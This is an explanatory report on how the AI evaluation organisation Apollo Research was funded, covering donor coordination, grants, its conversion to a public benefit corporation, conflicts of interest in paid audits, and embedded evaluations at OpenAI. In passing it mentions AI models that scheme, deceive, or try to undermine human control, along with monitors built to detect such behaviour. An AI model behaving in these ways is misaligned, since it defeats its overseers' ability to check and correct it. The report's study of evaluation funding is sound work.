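Suppose Carla and Dev each have $600,000 to give, and a laboratory has a funding gap of $600,000. Both think every $100,000 given to the laboratory does 10 units of good until the gap is full, and none after that. Carla values $100,000 for her second-choice project at 6 units and for Dev's at only 2, and Dev sees it the other way round. The table shows the total good as Carla judges it, then as Dev does.

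| | Dev funds the laboratory | Dev funds his second choice |
|---|---|---|
| Carla funds the laboratory | 60, 60 | 72, 96 |
| Carla funds her second choice | 96, 72 | 48, 48 |

Carla should hold back if she knows that Dev will pay, because 96 is more than 60, and pay if she knows that he won't, because 72 is more than 48. If she is unsure, she should hold back when she thinks he is more than 40 per cent likely to pay. If Carla and Dev each think the other is 50 per cent likely to pay, both hold back and the laboratory gets nothing, though both rate it above everything else.

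Enthusiasm can hurt an applicant because the more praise Carla hears for the laboratory, the more likely she is to think that Dev will pay, and so to hold back. Apollo reported that funders had held back for this reason, but did not name them. This is only Apollo's account, though Chen's comment shows that at least one person at a funder was thinking along these lines.

GiveWell prefers that the donors be open with each other and split the gap. If Carla and Dev each give the laboratory $300,000 and spend the rest on their own second choices, each counts 84 units of good. That is less than the 96 either would count if the other paid for everything, but far more than 48. The economist S. Nageeb Ali told GiveWell (2016) that splitting was defensible and could work without a large funder talking to every other donor. Michelle Hutchinson, commenting on the 2014 post, pointed out that donors who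 trusted each other's judgement wouldn't mind which of them paid. The conflict depends on Carla thinking little of Dev's second choice.

Splitting also requires donors to agree on the size of the gap. In 2014 GiveWell thought one of its recommended charities, SCI, should raise at most $6.3 million, while a donor planning to give $1 million preferred $8.3 million. They compromised on $6.8 million. Apollo's donors would have found this harder, since its figures for its first year ranged from $600,000 for three posts to $7 million for everything it could use. Until Apollo got permission to disclose its largest grants, outsiders also could not tell how much of any gap was left.

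Some of the donors coordinated. Hume and Hubinger divided their $300,000 openly, and the Fund took Lightspeed's awards into account when it set its own. Manifund's newsletter from that summer, *What we're funding (weeks 2-4)*, reports "a bit of 'funding chicken'" in cases where several regrantors might support a project, but does not say that this happened with Apollo. It presents Apollo as Manifund's largest grant to date and a case where three regrantors had worked together. Manifund had also set up a shared channel with Open Philanthropy, Lightspeed and other funders to exchange plans, and was considering a common application form.

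Commenters elsewhere said little about money. The comments under the launch post on LessWrong were mostly about research, such as what should happen after a test finds a dangerous ability. On the Effective Altruism Forum, one reader hoped that somebody would fund the group. Another asked why it had chosen to be a non-profit when audits might be lucrative, and Apollo Research answered that it had not yet decided. None of the commenters asked how the group had arrived at $1.4 million or what the starter funding included.

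### A small award in 2024

The Survival and Flourishing Fund gave Apollo much less in its second round, $251,000, although Apollo was by then larger and better known. About $224,000 of this came from the round's main group of recommenders, and most of the rest came from a simulated recommender that averaged everyone's estimates. Todd said that Apollo had a budget in the millions "but only received $250k", and listed it among the groups that other donors should consider.

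Competition partly explains the small award. Zvi Mowshowitz, who had also been a recommender in 2021, reported in *The Big Nonprofits Post* (2024) that this time there were more than twice as many applications, that their quality was higher, and that almost all came from groups that wanted to expand. Open Philanthropy's new grant may also have made Apollo look less in need. The Fund did not publish its recommenders' reasons, so the small award may reflect either a low opinion of Apollo or a belief that it would manage without the Fund's help.

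The Survival and Flourishing Fund also simulated how its recommenders would have spent a larger budget. *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2024 S-Process Round* (2024) apparently lists $110,000 for Apollo if the round had been $10 million larger, and nothing if it had been $5 million larger. The zero may be misleading, because the Fund left out amounts that were both under $100,000 and under a tenth of what the applicant had requested. Todd warned that the list was not very reliable, since the recommenders had put less thought into money they did not have. But the list gives no sign that they thought Apollo was badly underfunded, since Apollo would have received about 1 per cent of the extra $10 million, close to its share of the actual round.

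### Manifund looks back

In 2026 Manifund reviewed its early grants while raising money for another year of regranting, and named Apollo as one of six successes. It chose the six with help from a ranking by Claude, Anthropic's AI model. It called the Apollo grant "less exciting than some others", because Open Philanthropy and the Fund had already given about $2 million. It still thought its regrantors had supplied a significant part of Apollo's early funding. According to public figures, they gave about 12 per cent of what Apollo received in 2023.

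Manifund said it contributed $335,000 between August and December 2023. The five largest gifts in its ledger add up to almost exactly that amount, but the last of them, for $10,000, arrived about a year later.

Manifund also estimated a tenfold return on the grant, assuming that Apollo raised about $20 million from investors in 2026 after becoming a company. Both figures are Manifund's own estimates, and it did not show how it derived one from the other. Using later fundraising as a measure of impact is convenient, but it gives a donor little evidence of whether Apollo made AI safer. Manifund also didn't estimate how Apollo would have done without the grant. Apollo had already raised more than $2 million and would very probably have survived, so the regrantors' main contribution was to let it hire sooner.

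In 2023, Abramovitch wrote that he would bet that a review after 18 months to two years would find Apollo ahead of most other grants per dollar, though he admitted that this would be hard to measure. Manifund's list is roughly consistent with his prediction, but it came a year late, and Manifund was using it to ask for donations.

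## What does Apollo's case show about paying for independent evaluation?

By 2026, Apollo had taken money from donors, investors, governments, AI companies, and a fund that those companies helped to finance. Donors gave too little to support the organisation Apollo wanted to become. The others could often pay more, but taking their money created some of the conflicts of interest that Apollo's founders had worried about in 2023.

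| Payer | How far the money can grow | Main conflict of interest |
|---|---|---|
| Donors | A few million dollars a year for most groups, far more for a few | Some donors work for AI companies or own shares in them |
| Governments | As far as budgets and laws allow | Evaluators may also advise the government on which tests to require |
| AI companies | Beyond any likely fee | The client owns the model under test and can choose another evaluator |
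| Industry-backed fund | As far as its members wish | The same companies pay, but less directly |
| Investors | Tens of millions if a product looks promising | They need a return, which favours products over tests |

Donations leave an evaluator most free to criticise, but donors to AI safety often have ties to the industry. In its 2026 review, Manifund wrote that many of its best regrantors had worked for AI developers, and that people expected a lot of money from Anthropic and OpenAI to go to AI safety soon. An evaluator that relies on donors with Anthropic shares has some financial tie to Anthropic, though a much weaker one than if Anthropic paid its invoices.

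### From donations to contracts

In its launch post, Apollo Research wrote that trying to maximise profits from audits and similar services would create "obvious perverse incentives". It was unsure whether a for-profit company could fully share its mission. Whether it became one would depend on how much philanthropic money was available and whether it could find a product that both made money and increased safety. It promised that if it did, it would make sure it had no legal duty to maximise profit. In its Manifund application that summer, Apollo planned to become a public benefit corporation within a year, but the change took about two and a half years.

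Commercial income came sooner. By May 2024, the UK AI Safety Institute had hired Apollo Research to help build tests of models' ability to deceive. This was one of Apollo's first two contracts. Apollo did not identify the other or give the value of either. A government contract avoids the most obvious conflict of interest, because the government isn't selling the model. Apollo had also tested OpenAI's fine-tuning interface and advised an unnamed AI developer on part of its safety policy, but didn't say whether either job was paid.

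By December 2024, Apollo Research had income from both governments and frontier AI companies, and was starting partnerships with Amazon and Microsoft. It was still asking for large recurring donations, so the contracts had not ended its need for donors. Apollo says on its website that it ran evaluations for all the major AI developers in 2025.

Apollo later received a grant from the AI Safety Fund to build "black box scheming monitors", which look for signs of deception without examining a model's internals. Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*, published some time after June 2025, lists Apollo among 11 recipients that shared more than $5 million. That averages at least $450,000 each, but the Forum gave no figure for Apollo alone. The money came from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, and from philanthropic donors including Jaan Tallinn, already one of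 Apollo's main funders.

A pooled fund can put some distance between an evaluator and the companies it tests, depending on who runs it. The Meridian Institute managed this one at first. When Meridian announced that it was closing, the Frontier Model Forum, whose founding members are the same four companies, took over. The fund was also small. It had raised a little over $10 million since late 2023, and the Forum planned to spend what was left on narrow research projects.

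### Becoming a company

At the end of 2024, Apollo seemed to be turning into a free-standing charity. Its new American entity, the Apollo Research AI Foundation, had just gained non-profit status. But in January 2026 Apollo announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation. It said that demand for its research and evaluations was growing quickly and that a non-profit would struggle to meet it. It thought that safety research needed to be much larger and that a company could grow more easily. It also expected frontier AI safety to become a large market and wanted to help shape it.

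Apollo did not list a shortage of donations among its reasons. Its repeated appeals for long-term donors suggest that this mattered too.

The investment firm 50Y led the company's seed round, an early sale of shares, and nine other investors joined, including Juniper Ventures, Macroscopic Ventures and the entrepreneur Bryan Johnson. Investors offered more than Apollo accepted, but Apollo did not publish how much it raised. Manifund estimated the round at about $20 million, nearly four times what Apollo's known donors had given by the end of 2024. Manifund also put Apollo's staff at around 40. At the 2023 planning rate of $200,000 per person, 40 people would cost $8 million a year, so $20 million would last two and a half years without other income.

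Apollo raised this money to build products, though, and evaluation is a separate part of its work. Its main product, Watcher, monitors AI agents that write and run code, and can block unwanted actions or help companies analyse failures. The investors therefore showed they would back an AI safety software business, but not that they would pay for independent evaluation. Apollo still expected philanthropy to pay for part of its governance work and some of its research.

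Apollo's research priorities also changed. Apollo Research's *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) describes evaluations as its "second priority", behind the study of how scheming arises. Apollo gave a scientific reason: tests of today's models can't show what the next generation will do. It also said that large evaluation campaigns remained central to the research. There is no evidence that investors pushed for the change, but a donor who gave in 2023 to expand a team of evaluators now has a less direct claim on what Apollo does.

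Selling products also creates a conflict of interest that the founders did not discuss in 2023. Apollo planned to sell first to companies at the forefront of building or using AI agents, which could include developers whose models it evaluates. A developer that bought Watcher could then threaten to cancel both that contract and its evaluation contract. For much the same reason, financial regulators restrict accounting firms from selling many kinds of consulting to companies they audit.

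Donors had paid for much of the research that the new company wanted to use. Apollo hired an outside firm to value this intellectual property, and the company bought it from the non-profit at that price. The non-profit was to spend its remaining money on its original mission, for example by supporting other work on evaluations. This arrangement is fair in principle, but Apollo did not publish the valuation, so donors cannot judge the price.

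Apollo also reserved the third and sixth seats on its board for "mission directors", who may put the mission ahead of other considerations and must be independent of the company and its funders. The board had three seats at the time of the announcement, so the mission director had one vote in three. Mission directors would have the same share of votes on a six-seat board, and in neither case could they outvote the others. The first mission director was Daniel Kokotajlo, who had been an official adviser to Apollo since April 2024 and so already knew its management well. The arrangement usefully puts someone on the board with a clear duty to object, but it gives that person no veto. Apollo said it was working on further safeguards.

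### How far could donations go?

METR, the older evaluation group, raised far more from donors. In the first half of 2023, when METR was still the evals team of the Alignment Research Center, the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $3,247,000 for it. That was the largest award in the Fund's *SFF-2023-H1 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2023). It was more than six times what the Fund itself gave Apollo later that year, and more than twice Apollo's $1.4 million funding gap at launch.

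In October 2024, METR received about $17 million through the Audacious Project, a group of large philanthropic donors based at TED, the conference organisation. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* describes this as part of roughly $38 million for Canary, its joint project with the research institute RAND. METR's share was more than three times what Apollo's known donors had given in total by the end of 2024. The Audacious Project's members include the Gates Foundation and MacKenzie Scott, so METR had found donors well beyond the small circle Apollo relied on.

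On Manifund's *Apollo Research* page, Apollo compared itself with Redwood Research, which started with $10 million, about five times what Apollo had raised by the summer of 2023. Redwood was more a research laboratory than an evaluator, so the comparison is little help in judging what an evaluator needs, but it shows that donors would sometimes pay for a large safety group from the beginning. The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended another $1,098,000 for Redwood in early 2023.

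By 2026, donors were making much larger grants. Manifund reported that Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, had granted $160 million to Resolution, an AI safety organisation that had merged with one of Manifund's early grantees. This was Coefficient's largest AI safety grant, and it is strong evidence that philanthropy can support an organisation of Apollo's size. But a group can't plan on a grant like that, and most groups will never get one. Apollo's practical problem was that its donors did not offer enough money for long enough.

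### Do fees compromise an evaluator?

The main objection to fees is that an evaluator wants its clients to come back. It can favor them without falsifying anything, by choosing easier tests, describing a worrying result more gently, or accepting a narrower question than it would like.

Apollo tries to limit the danger with rules, some of which it published in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025). It asks for a fair market price and refuses work if payment depends on the result. It takes no grants or investments, outside evaluation contracts, from organisations it evaluates or expects to evaluate. Staff stay out of evaluations of companies in which they have a financial interest. Apollo also refuses work that would misrepresent its findings.

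The ban on payment by results removes the most direct incentive to write a mild report, but an evaluator may still hope to be hired again. Suppose it charges a developer $1 million a year. After a mild report the developer is 90 per cent likely to rehire it, and after a harsh one only 50 per cent likely. The evaluator receives its full fee either way, as the ban requires, but the harsh report reduces its expected income the next year from $900,000 to $500,000. The $400,000 difference would pay two people at Apollo's 2023 planning rate.

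The expected loss is smaller when the evaluator has more clients. It is 4 per cent of annual fees with ten clients of equal size and 20 per cent with two. Only a handful of companies build the most advanced models, so an evaluator that specialises in them cannot easily reach ten clients. The danger also falls if donations or government contracts make up more of its income.

Apollo's rule on outside grants is hard to apply to the AI Safety Fund. OpenAI and Anthropic had put money into the fund, and Apollo evaluated models for both. A grant from the fund may not count as a grant from either company, particularly since philanthropic donors also contributed, but some of the money still came from the two companies. Recusal works when one employee owns shares in a client, but not when the whole organisation depends on that client, because no unaffected colleague can take over.

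The best argument for fees is that the companies have the money and create the need for the tests. If they pay nothing, donors subsidise safety checks for some of the richest firms in the world. Apollo argues that evaluators should receive fair pay, as they do in established industries, though it presents direct fees as the arrangement for now and allows for other mechanisms once the field matures.

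Scale also has a scientific benefit. Apollo Research acknowledges in its papers that developers know far more about their own training runs than outsiders can. But looking for scheming takes skills that building a model does not, and an outside group can develop those skills once and use them at several companies. Apollo adds that this works only if outside assessments become normal, since a single cooperative developer would not justify the effort. If they did become normal, each client would also be less important to the evaluator's budget.

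Access is a weaker argument for fees, because developers have also opened their systems to groups they do not pay. And donations don't make an evaluator independent of the company that controls the model. METR (2026) opened its June 2026 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol by disclosing that it had worked under a non-disclosure agreement and that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve the post. In return, METR had received access to the model's unedited reasoning and other confidential information. An evaluator with ample donations can refuse such terms, but it may then have nothing to evaluate.

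### Inside OpenAI

In September 2026 leaders of the big AI companies promised to let outside evaluators work inside them with access similar to an employee's. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) welcomes the promise but warns that the evaluations "may not amount to much" if the evaluators lack access or resources, or if companies ignore their findings. On 16 November OpenAI introduced its first four groups in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*: Apollo, METR, the non-profit laboratory Transluce and the interpretability company Goodfire.

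Apollo is sending six people to work inside OpenAI for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They will look for signs that models try to undermine human control over themselves or their successors. They plan to examine whether training encourages this behavior, whether tests can provoke it, whether it happens when OpenAI's staff use the models, and whether it would be visible in a model's reasoning.

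The groups have different financial relationships with OpenAI. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that neither Transluce nor its staff will accept payment for its six-week project, though OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides equipment and a place to work. Goodfire's main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that this looked a lot like contract work. Apollo's general policy of asking for market-rate pay suggests but does not confirm that OpenAI is paying it. At the 2023 planning rate, six people for four months would cost $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI and about 5 per cent of the annual cost of a 40-person Apollo.

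Transluce refused payment but still does not control the terms. OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends and decides whether to grant requests for more access. OpenAI can ask for confidential material to be removed from the report, and Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce can still say publicly what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions. A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the complete findings.

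Under Apollo's terms, OpenAI may request the removal of confidential information, including evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from conversations with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal. These protections make it harder for OpenAI to hide a restriction, but they can't replace the missing evidence.

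That limit has already mattered. On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that OpenAI had narrowed the project, which could leave Apollo unable to determine whether the models can act against users or whether safeguards would detect it if they did. Mowshowitz had welcomed the pilot and its choice of evaluators, but thought it fell well short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised in September. Transluce also says its own access is not comparable to an employee's.

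### Who hires the auditor?

OpenAI presented the pilot as part of its commitments under the White House accord, a voluntary agreement between AI companies and the US government signed in September 2026. Six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Illinois has gone further with SB 315, a law that will require large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

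These commitments could give evaluators the steady demand that Apollo lacked in 2023. They would also remove one form of pressure, because a developer that must have an audit can't respond to a harsh report by giving up audits. But if it can choose its auditor, it can still look for a more lenient one. In the earlier example, the chance of losing the client after a harsh report could even rise if new audit firms competed for the work. Apollo says it wants to prevent a "race to the bottom" in the quality of evaluations, but one careful firm can't do this alone if its competitors are cheaper and more lenient.

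One solution is for developers to pay into a common fund and for a regulator to choose the auditor. The companies would still pay, but an auditor would no longer lose its next contract by annoying the company it had just examined. The regulator would need enough expertise to choose well, and the fund would need clearer separation from the industry than the AI Safety Fund had after the Frontier Model Forum took it over.

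Apollo has an interest in how governments settle these questions. It advises them on AI policy, planned to open a Washington office in June 2026, and could earn money from audits that new laws require. Its advice may still be right, and few people have as much experience testing models for deception. But governments that take its advice and donors that pay for its policy work should know about that interest.
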